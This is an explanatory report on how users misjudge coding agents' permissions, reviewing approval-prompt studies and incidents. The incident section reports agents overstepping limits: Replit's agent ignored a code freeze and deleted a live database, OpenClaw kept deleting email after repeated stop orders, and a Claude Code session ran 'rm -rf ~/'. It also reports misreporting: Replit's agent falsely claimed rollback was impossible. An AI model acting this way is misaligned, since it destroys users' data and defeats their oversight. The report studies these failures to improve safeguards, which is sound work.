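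Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would not have blocked any necessary action. They couldn't have known that in advance, and they may have thought it prudent to keep the choice open.

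People who set their own rules approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40 per cent among people asked to approve every action. Part of this gap could come from selection, because anyone who chose "never" didn't see the prompt, which left only the people more willing to approve. But selection can't explain all of it, because even with those who chose "never" included, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people who set their own rules, compared with 12 of the 34 asked to approve every action.

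Beforehand, Yan asked participants how they would want the assistant to handle actions similar to those in the task. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said should never happen. Yan can't tell whether they had reconsidered the particular case or just clicked through.

Removing harmless prompts is a popular way to help people notice the important ones, and the group with model review provides a small test of it. Seven of this group's 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group asked to approve every action. If fewer prompts sharpened people's attention, the group with model review should have blocked more overreach, but it blocked slightly less. However, the session was short, and people who had seen only 18 prompts may not have been tired of them yet.

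Approving overreach was also sometimes reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome. The study measured whether people kept an agent to its task, whereas Anthropic's study measured whether they stopped something dangerous.

Random assignment was also incomplete, because Yan added 19 participants to the group with their own rules after it had ended. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, however, the gap between this group and the full-approval group was larger, at 25 points. The participants were not programmers, and the study's four broad categories are much cruder than the rules in a coding agent.

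With those cautions, the finding is relevant to a developer who adds an ask rule for `git push` to auto mode. The rule doesn't make her any more likely to refuse a bad push. If she is sure she never wants the agent to push, she can use a deny rule instead.

### Prompts that show where an action leads

An approval prompt sometimes lacks the information a user needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent has copied the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. Similarly, someone who sees only a request to run `npm test` can't tell that the agent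 has edited the test script.

Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions. The first screen had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it summarized the combined effect of the steps in one statement and linked to those steps. One such statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

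| Screen | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the effect seemed to reduce bad approvals further. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more, so the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of these screens.

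This study supports the prediction, based on research on transparency in unmanned vehicles, that a fuller prompt would help people reject bad actions. But the fuller prompt slowed them down more than predicted. They took twice as long with the fullest screen as with the shortest, and their ratings of mental workload rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale. At 33 seconds each, a hundred such prompts would take 55 minutes, so in a coding agent they would be practical only for the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

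Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45 per cent of bad requests even with the shortest prompt, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. However, half of all requests in the study were bad, and reviewing them was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers faced one bad request among many good ones while doing something else, which is closer to a developer's working day. The study therefore provides better evidence about which screen is clearer than about how many bad requests would get through in practice.

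### Checking partway or only at the end

A user can also check work after the agent has done it, either once at the end or at intervals. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared these two schedules in an experiment with 48 people, most of whom often used language models.

In an initial study, eight people supervised existing agents and followed a common sequence. They looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. Checking late makes the search and the repeated work longer, but checking often takes time even when nothing is wrong.

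Zhou and colleagues wrote this tradeoff as an expected time. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step $i$ and will next check it at step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T_{i,j} = c_j + P_{i,j}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\,(D_m + F_m + R_m + V_{m-1}).$$

Here $c_j$ is the time the check takes, $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that all the steps since $i$ are correct, and $V_j$ is the shortest expected time from a verified step $j$ to the end. $Q_m$ is the probability that the first error was at step $m$. If it was, the user spends time $D_m$ finding the error and $F_m$ explaining the correction, and the agent spends $R_m$ redoing the work. The program works backwards from the final step, choosing the next check that gives the smallest total expected time.

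Users therefore check more often where the agent is unreliable. In a five-step example whose first two steps are the most likely to fail, a user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

In the experiment, participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with each checking schedule, and the planted error was in the same position both times. Checking partway reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent. The saving was 17 per cent for shopping, 16 per cent for the game and 7 per cent for image editing.

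Nearly all of the time saved by intermediate checks came from early errors. The checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong near the start and about 2 per cent when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Each check was also 38 per cent quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred to check at the end.

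The design of Zhou's study may explain why participants had this preference despite the evidence that people tire of prompts. They saw only a few checkpoints in each task, and at each one they judged a result they could see instead of predicting what a command would do. Six of every seven trials also contained an error, so careful checking was often useful.

The agent's reliability affects how well the result carries over to current tools. Zhou and colleagues assumed success rates for each step at which only about a third of tasks would finish without an error. An agent that got 99 per cent of steps right would complete 89 per cent of 12-step tasks correctly, so most intermediate checks would interrupt good work. None of the tasks involved programming, where tests already check some of the work without the user.

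A checkpoint can't replace an approval prompt for irreversible actions. If the agent deletes a live database at step 3 and the user checks at step 5, the redo time in the equation doesn't represent the loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### How Hedwig learns when to ask

*Hedwig* describes a command-line coding agent that adjusts its check-ins to each developer's past decisions. Its designers at the University of Washington surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. The respondents preferred check-ins at milestones. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code, and 10 mentioned security weaknesses.

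Hedwig keeps firm limits separate from learned preferences. If a developer forbids changes to the production settings, the harness enforces the rule whatever the model does. Softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, goes into the model's prompt when it seems relevant.

For actions that no firm limit covers, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features of the proposed action. They include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The method is logistic regression, which combines the features $x_1$ to $x_{13}$ into a number between 0 and 1:

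$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\cdots+w_{13}x_{13})}}$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each feature counts, and Hedwig adjusts them after every decision the developer makes. In the demonstration, an action with a score above 0.90 ran silently and appeared only in the summary at the end of the session. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it ran with a brief notification, and below 0.20, Hedwig stopped to ask the developer. Hedwig would ask more readily about a file after the developer had denied changes to it three times, and less readily about another file after the developer had approved changes to it five times.

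The evaluation of Hedwig had no human participants. The designers generated 20 decisions for an imaginary cautious developer and 20 for a permissive one, and trained Hedwig on each set. Hedwig then made 11 file changes across two small programming tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive developer about none.

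| Agent | Imaginary developer | Times it asked | Wanted check-ins it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None wanted |
| Claude Code with written instructions | Permissive | 0 | None wanted |

Claude Code did not ask about two changes that its instruction file had explicitly told it to ask about. Hedwig flagged both, but it also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. The count of interruptions left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each condition ran only once, so Hedwig's designers present the results as an illustration.

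Hedwig's main difficulty is that an approval may not show trust. If a developer approves prompts by reflex, as most of Anthropic's testers may have done, a system that treats approvals as trust will learn to stop requesting approval for actions the developer approved without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could help, but nobody has tested it with a tired user.

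A learned threshold is also harder to predict than a rule, because the developer would have to combine 13 weights in her head to know whether the next change will trigger a prompt. She can run a command to list her stored preferences and the current thresholds, and she can withdraw trust from one area of the code. The end-of-session summary separates check-ins that the policy required from those the model made on its own. But individual weights can be misleading. In one illustration, the weight on risky kinds of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one, the opposite of what their decisions would suggest. Other weights may have compensated, but a user who looked only at that weight would draw the wrong conclusion.

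### Decisions and understanding

These studies recorded different things, and only some of them tested what people understood:

| Study | What it recorded | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval or refusal of one command | None reported |
| Yan | Rules, approvals and time | Participants rated their own understanding |
| Hossain and colleagues | Approvals, time and confidence | A comprehension score for the requests under review |
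| Zhou and colleagues | Time and preference | Participants had to find the agent's first error |
| *Hedwig* | Check-ins with imaginary developers | None, because nobody took part |

Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it but didn't understand it, or those who understood it but thought the environment would contain the damage. Each group would need a different remedy. Fewer prompts might help the first group, a plainer description might help the second, and the third may need to see whether a sandbox is on. Anthropic could have separated the groups by asking testers, right after they answered, what the command would have done.

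People's own ratings can't replace measurements of how much overreach gets through. In Yan's study, participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups. The people whose scheme let the most overreach through felt as well informed and as much in control as the others.

Hossain's comprehension score and Zhou's search for errors come closer to testing whether users know the agent's state, but they cover only its pending action and its history. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites work by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. This finding concerns students' understanding of the code rather than their knowledge of what the agent was free to do next.

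None of these experiments tested whether participants knew which actions would run without a prompt, or what could start the agent again after they left. An experimenter could ask about both in a study like Anthropic's by pausing some sessions at the dangerous prompt. If participants who knew the permission mode refused the command no more often than those who didn't, a clearer status display would be unlikely to improve their approval decisions, though it might still help them decide when to leave the agent unattended.

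## Incidents in which people misjudged an agent's state

Nobody has yet measured how often users are wrong about what a coding agent is free to do. Incidents provide examples of these mistakes, because people who have lost data often explain afterwards what they had believed.

Users can misjudge an agent's state for two reasons. Either the tool doesn't show the relevant fact in a way they can read correctly in time (a display failure), or they rely on a limit that nothing outside the model enforces (an enforcement failure). One can tell these apart by asking whether the harm would still have happened if the user had known the agent's state perfectly. If the user would have avoided the harm, a clearer display could have been enough. If the user could only have watched, preventing it would have required a technical limit. Asking instead whether a limit would have prevented the harm is less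 useful, because a strict enough limit prevents almost any accident but also blocks much of the agent's work.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for companies that sell software by subscription, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent on Replit, an online service for writing and running software. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and almost as many on companies.

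Lemkin's first misjudgment concerned the agent's permissions. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it existed only as text in the conversation. Fortune (2025) made it sound like a setting, describing it as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to live systems. A notice that the freeze couldn't be enforced could have persuaded Lemkin to stop using the agent, but it couldn't have given him what he wanted, an agent that would discuss the project without being able to alter it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning-only mode for that purpose, though SaaStr doubted it would be a true freeze.

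Lemkin was also wrong about which data the agent could reach. SaaStr writes that it never occurred to the team that the preview and live versions of the app shared a database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production at the time. Letting the agent experiment would have been reasonable if the test data had been separate, so this resembles a mode error. A label marking the data as live might have led him to save a copy first or use invented records.

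Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and restricted the agent to the development side by default. On 1 August, Replit announced in its changelog a redesigned database pane that made the two easier to tell apart, though the separation also protects users who never open the pane.

After the deletion, Lemkin misjudged what he could undo. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he was able to recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it may have had no basis for its answer. A list of restore points beside the database would probably have been enough to show Lemkin that the agent was wrong. He told Fortune that, knowing what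 he knew now, he would have challenged what it told him.

### A home directory deleted by one command

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository and lost their home directory. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the post. The user had Claude examine the log, and it identified the command responsible, which Willison (2025) also quoted:

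`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm -rf` deletes everything listed after it, including whole folders, without asking for confirmation. The first three items are relative paths, so they normally refer to folders inside the project. The last, `~/`, means the user's home directory, which on a Mac contains the desktop, documents and saved passwords. The user thought the agent was tidying one repository, but its commands could delete anything the user's own account could delete.

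tamnd started a Hacker News discussion titled *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*. One commenter warned about `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the option that turns off approval prompts, but the post doesn't mention that option. It is unclear what the screen showed before the deletion.

If prompts were on, the user approved a command that was dangerous because of two characters at the end of a line. In that case the display failed, even though it showed the exact command. A prompt stating that the command would delete the whole home folder would have been harder to misread, although Anthropic's testers approved commands that the company considered obviously dangerous. If prompts were off, the command ran as soon as the agent requested it, so no description could have warned the user in time.

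A sandbox that blocked changes outside the project would have worked in either case. The agent could still have deleted the three project folders, but that may have been part of the job. Claude Code's current check on deleting the home directory is narrower and targets this kind of command.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the interruption. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The table compares the newspaper's account, as Reuters and other outlets relayed it, with Amazon's.

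| | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A user's error in configuring access, which could have happened with any tool or by hand |
| Extent | 13 hours, in a system that customers used | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other events | A second outage involving the company's AI tools | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |
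| Basis | Four unnamed people familiar with the matter | The company's own investigation |

The two versions conflict less than the dispute suggests. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, so someone had underestimated what the engineer's role allowed. A role is a set of permissions in a cloud account, and an agent working under it can use all of them. These permissions are separate from the harness's permission mode, so a developer could check every setting in her coding agent and still not know that it could delete a production system.

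Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action by default, according to an AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. But one of the newspaper's sources, quoted by PC Gamer, said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention". The public accounts don't establish whether someone had turned off the prompts, approved a broad class of actions in advance, or approved the deletion itself. They also leave unclear whether the interface showed the engineer the deletion or showed nothing.

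How much a role permits matters more when an agent uses it than when a person does, even if the configuration error is the same. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that person would have had to choose to do it. An engineer who assigns an agent a small repair also lets it take any other action the role permits, including ones the engineer would never have considered.

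A one-line warning that the session could delete production systems might have prompted the engineer to switch to a narrower role, whereas a full list of cloud permissions would be too long to help someone about to start a repair. The narrower role would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had read the warning. Amazon's published remedy includes mandatory peer review for production access, which is useful if the reviewer examines the role but less so if approval becomes routine.

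### An inbox and three messages to stop

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. OpenClaw does more than write software, but it handled her mail by running shell commands, as a coding agent does with files. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting messages in bulk.

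Yue believed that her instruction was still in force. In the explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which she admitted had made her overconfident. If the test inbox never filled the context window, running the workflow there could not have revealed the problem.

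The explanation is her own, and she wasn't fully sure of it. Before the accident, she had also searched the agent's files for instructions to be proactive and deleted those she found, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she might have missed something. If so, she didn't realize that one of the agent's inputs had disappeared and another remained.

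Once the deletions started, however, the chat did display the agent's commands, and her screenshot shows one with the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals and by name, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended its processes there.

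Yue saw the problem, understood it and knew what she wanted to happen within a few minutes. A clearer view of the agent's work would have added little at that stage. She wrongly believed that her messages could interrupt the agent, and understanding everything else correctly didn't protect her email. A warning when the agent's context was compacted might have helped, but only if she had seen it before the first deletion. Read-only access to the mailbox, or a rule in the harness requiring approval for each deletion, would have protected her email even if the model had lost every instruction.

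OpenClaw soon expanded the list of messages it treats as commands to halt. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the list now includes "stop openclaw" and "please stop". InstantClaw's *OpenClaw v2026.2.24 Update* places the change in a release dated the day after her post. Her last message should now stop the agent, but users still have to know which wording the software treats as a command.

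The agent later apologised and told Yue it had saved her requirement to its memory as a hard rule. Stored memory is only text that the model may fail to follow, but a user could easily mistake the saved rule for a new technical limit.

### Evaluations that had internet access

Even people who test agents professionally can be wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had reached the systems of three real organisations during practice exercises run with a partner company, Irregular. Both companies believed the machines had no internet access, and the models' prompt included this claim, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

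The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but neither company noticed the misconfiguration until July. They misjudged the agent's permissions, specifically its network access. The operators had based the prompt's description of the environment on their own false assumption. Asking the model would have been a poor check because it had received the same false description. A developer makes a similar mistake if she trusts her settings file when her sandbox has failed to start.

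Anthropic says the companies could have exposed the error by testing every route to the internet before starting, monitoring the logs during the runs, or reviewing the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. So the records contained evidence of the error, but nobody had set up a warning to alert an operator to it.

Unlike Yue, the operators would have had time to act on a clearer display. If the control panel had tested the connection and shown "internet reachable", they would almost certainly have postponed the exercise. A harness could also try to contact an outside address before each run and block the run if the attempt succeeded. At this scale, an automatic block would be much safer than a display, because Anthropic later had 141,006 runs to review and nobody could have watched a status light for each one.

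### What case reports cannot show

These incidents show that particular misjudgments can happen, but not how common they are. Developers don't usually publish accounts of misunderstanding their permission settings when nothing went wrong. The cases also can't show how much a misjudgment adds to the risk of harm. Suppose users misjudge the agent's state in 3,000 of 10,000 sessions, and ten sessions end in serious harm. If three of those ten involve a misjudgment, the rate of harm is 0.1 per cent whether or not the user was mistaken. If nine do, mistaken users face about 21 times the risk that other users do. Someone who collects only accidents involving misjudgment would find three cases or nine, and couldn't tell whether misjudgment raised the risk without counting the other sessions.

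Harmful sessions can go unreported too. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old transcripts, after OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident. The two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't detected anything. Few individual developers search their past sessions this way.

The press also favours incidents that make a good story. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) opens with the fact that Yue works on AI safety. An office manager who lost the same emails might have attracted no attention. The AI Incident Database's entry on her case, *Incident 1542* (2026), dates from June, almost four months after the event. The number of entries in such a database therefore depends partly on which incidents people chose to publicise and when somebody added them.

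Some details of these incidents changed as they were retold. Replit's agent deleted a database, but Windows Central and NDTV wrote that it had deleted a code base. The Reddit user was still trying to find out whether the loss was reversible, while a later overview by the Japanese technology site @IT called the data unrecoverable. Goldman wrote that Yue lost her entire inbox, Windows Central wrote that she lost hundreds of emails, and the incident database lists an attempt by the agent to delete them.

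Many of the accounts also come from people and companies with something to protect or sell. Amazon was defending its own product. Docker, which retold the home-directory case in a series of "horror stories", sells tools for isolating agents. Lemkin was a harmed customer, but he also had an audience for the story, and heise online reports that he described the app as a demonstration, though one with real data. Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In July it blamed a misunderstanding with its partner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second makes the mistake sound less shared.

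Part of the explanation comes from a model in two of the cases. Claude pointed to a specific command in the Reddit user's log, which anyone with the log could check. The claim that Replit's agent "panicked" at empty query results is much weaker, because it rests on the agent's own description of its motives. @IT gives a different motive, that the agent thought recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

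Outsiders could settle some of these questions with the full transcript, the permission settings at the time and a record of what appeared on the screen. Masad promised a postmortem of the Replit case. Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the home-directory case, one line of the session log would show whether the user had seen the command before it ran.

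## Choosing a tool by its feature list or by what it shows of its state

Users could have caught some of these misjudgments before they relied on the tool. If Jason Lemkin had deleted one invented record in the preview version of his app and then looked for it in the live version, he would have learned that the two shared a database. He could not have learned this from a product page that listed built-in databases, because that description could be true whether or not the two versions shared one.

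### Reading about a tool and trying it

*DESMET* (Kitchenham, Linkman and Law, 1997) identifies nine ways to evaluate software engineering tools and gives detailed guidelines for three: feature analysis, case studies and formal experiments. In a feature analysis, an evaluator lists the properties she needs and checks each product against the list. For a coding agent, she would use product pages, comparison tables and benchmark scores, and could learn whether a product has a sandbox or can run scheduled jobs.

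To judge an agent by its visible state, she runs a trial session instead. She then checks whether she can say what the agent may do, what it has read, what could make it act and what it has done. An ordinary half-hour of work would be a weak test, because the most confusing events are rare. Summer Yue's email workflow ran for weeks on a small test inbox before it failed on her real one. The trial has to force such events, preferably in a scrap repository:

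1. Start with the default settings. Write down whether the agent will need approval to run the tests, edit a file and push a commit, then request all three.
2. Give an approval that lasts longer than one action. Close the session, open another and repeat the request, then find where the tool lists the approval.
3. Type a restriction, make the tool compact the conversation, and work out whether the agent still has the restriction.
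4. Schedule a job for five minutes later and close the window. Afterwards, find out what the job did and under which permissions.

She should write down each answer before checking it, and note how long it took. If the tool gives her no way to check, that counts against it too. Her general impression of clarity is a poor substitute for these checks, since the people in Yan's experiment who let the most overreach through felt as well informed as the others.

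### Two products with approval controls

Claude Code and Codex would both get a tick for approval controls in a feature table. According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, they differ in what that tick means:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approval controls | Yes | Yes |
| Default | In recent versions, a classifier decides on most actions | Commands run in a sandbox without network access, and most prompts concern leaving it |
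| How long a grant lasts | Approval of `npm test` carries over to later sessions in the repository; approval of file edits ends with the session | Trust in a hook lasts until someone changes the hook's definition |
| Where the user sees grants | `/permissions` lists saved rules and their files | `/hooks` lists hooks; `/permissions` switches the approval settings |

With default settings, Claude Code may push a developer's work to a shared repository without prompting her first, but Codex should prompt her before pushing.

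The grants in the third row differ in kind because Claude Code's apply to commands and file edits, while Codex's apply to a hook. To compare approvals of commands, she needs a command that triggers a prompt in both products. `npm test` may not, because Codex can run it inside the sandbox and Claude Code's classifier may allow it. She could put Claude Code in Manual mode, ask both agents to install a package from the internet, choose the longest-lasting approval offered, and repeat the request in a new session. This takes a few minutes and tests the versions she will use.

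A single tick on a feature list can also cover controls that work differently within the same product. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes how users can watch, redirect and stop Copilot's work. Copilot acts on a new instruction only after it finishes its current tool call, so a message can't halt a long command that is already running. Stopping a session ends the run but keeps any commits Copilot has already pushed.

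Copilot's cloud agent sessions are visible by default to anyone with access to the repository, while local sessions stay private until the user shares them. A feature-list entry such as "Session history: yes" doesn't show this difference. A developer might assume that cloud sessions are private too and paste a customer's details into one that all her colleagues can read.

### What companies disclose about their agents

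A feature table can include only what somebody has published or tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. It is based on public documents and correspondence with companies, not on tests of how the agents behaved. The Index includes Claude Code and Codex but leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

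Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17 per cent). Among the entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, information was missing for 135 of 240 (56 per cent). Nine agents had scores on capability benchmarks, while 25 had no published results from the company's own safety tests. A year earlier, in *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found ample information on what agents could do but little on how companies managed the risks.

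Disclosure was also uneven for features that help users supervise an agent. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Ten gave users a detailed record of actions and the model's reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. The researchers distinguished between finding no information about a feature and confirming that it was absent, so a blank in the Index doesn't prove that a feature is missing. They gave every company four weeks to make corrections, but by publication only 23 per cent had responded, and 4 of 30 had made substantive comments.

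Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. That information helps a buyer who wants to know how a company tests its product, but it doesn't show users the state of a session. A developer could read every safety report Anthropic has published without learning that an approval given this morning will cover tonight's scheduled job. A tool can also show active permissions clearly even if its maker publishes nothing about its tests.

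Such tables also go out of date. The Index notes that terminal-based agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. That was true of Claude Code's default settings until August 2026. A buyer who relied on the description in September would have expected prompts that most new sessions no longer showed.

### Preferences before and after use

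*Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies, using simulated digital players, of whether people want the same product after using it as they did when they had only read about it. Each study had 130 to 190 undergraduate participants, according to CBS News' *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users*.

In one study, people judged products by their features alone. They expected models with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and still tended to choose them, whatever their level of expertise. In another, participants chose the features for their own product, and most added many even though they expected this to make it harder to use. In the last study, people evaluated media players with a low, medium or high number of features before and after using them. Ease of use mattered more to them after use, and capability mattered less.

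The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006) reports that 66 per cent preferred the model with the most features before use, but 56 per cent preferred a simpler one after use. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* describes one comparison, between a video player with 21 features and one with seven.

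The two percentages come from different studies. If about 150 people answered each question, the 95 per cent interval around the 56 per cent figure would run from 48 to 64 per cent, so it wouldn't establish that most people prefer a simpler model. The drop in support for the model with the most features, from 66 per cent to at most 44 per cent, is stronger evidence because it would be hard to attribute to chance with samples of that size.

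Trying a product may not change people's preferences for long. Hamilton and Thompson (2007), in *Is There a Substitute for Direct Experience?*, compared reading a product's description with using the product. In one of their studies, participants used two virtual music players, one that held more songs and one that was easier to use, and most preferred the easier one. Two weeks later, the same people read descriptions of both players and preferred the one with more songs (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Direct and indirect product experiences*, 2007). A team that ran a careful trial of several tools could likewise go back to favouring the one with the longer feature list when its contract comes up for renewal.

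Even when people were given more information about a product, they formed different preferences from reading about it than from trying it. But the preferences were much the same if people first did an exercise in thinking about how they would accomplish a goal. Someone who can't try a coding agent could therefore write out, step by step, how she would withdraw an approval or find out what ran overnight. Hamilton and Thompson also found that trying a product made less difference when people were choosing for somebody else, as a manager does when buying for a team.

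Specifications can influence people even when they try the product. In *Specification Seeking*, Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009) found this effect even when the specifications added little or no new information, and even when participants had made them up. A developer who plans to try an agent and look at its scores should therefore try it first.

### How far this carries over to professional tools

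These experiments give reason to doubt choices based only on feature lists, but they don't predict how many developers would change their minds. The students used a simulated player briefly, while a developer may use her agent all day and save hours with a feature that took her a week to learn.

Ease of use is also different from legibility, and for coding agents the two can conflict. An agent that never interrupts is easy to use, but its user sees fewer of its commands before they run. If a company asked its developers which of two agents they preferred after trying both for an afternoon, they might choose the one whose state they understood less, so the trial needs questions with right and wrong answers.

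Hospitals face a similar choice when they buy infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate. A nurse has to know what the pump will do next, and a mistake can cause serious harm. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (Herrero, Cano and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals usually select medical technology by function and price, without examining how staff will use it. Yet in a network of more than 150 US hospitals with over 30,000 pumps from four manufacturers, one manufacturer's pumps had five times as many use errors as those of the other three.

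Many pumps include software that checks doses for mistakes. In some studies, staff used it only 45 to 80 per cent of the time, so a hospital could pay for this protection and often go without it. Similarly, a developer could buy a sandbox and never switch it on.

Herrero and colleagues searched for purchases in which a hospital had tested how well people could operate the pumps. Only five of the 233 articles they retrieved described such a purchase. An Ontario hospital that was buying 500 pumps had 14 nurses and three anaesthetists try three models. After ten minutes of training, they carried out six tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The evaluators counted all errors, critical errors, and critical errors that went undetected, and could rank the three pumps on the results. Another Canadian hospital group chose its pump based on a test with five to seven people for each use.

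These cases show that an organisation can run such a test with a small group and get a usable answer. *Prioritizing Patient Safety*, a study of pump purchases in Spain, describes the tests as feasible given enough time, planning and a mix of specialists. But the results Herrero and colleagues list measure performance in the tests, so they don't establish that patients later came to less harm. A coding agent also changes more often than a pump, so a developer would have to repeat parts of her trial after major updates.

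### What is known about developers' choices

Surveys show much more about which coding agents developers use than about why they chose them. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026. About 39 per cent used Claude Code at work, up from 18 per cent in January, and 31 per cent used it more than any other AI coding tool. Codex rose from 3 to 16 per cent over the same period. Copilot fell from 29 to 21 per cent in a year.

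Familiarity alone doesn't explain these changes. More developers had heard of Cursor (75 per cent) than of Codex (65 per cent), but fewer used Cursor (12 per cent). Among those who had heard of Codex, the share who used it rose from about 11 per cent in January to about 25 per cent. They may have wanted a better model, a lower price or a particular feature, or their employers may have chosen for them. JetBrains, which sells its own coding tools, didn't publish reasons, and no other survey from 2026 seems to give them. The JetBrains survey also ended before auto mode became Claude Code's default, so it can't show how users reacted to that change.

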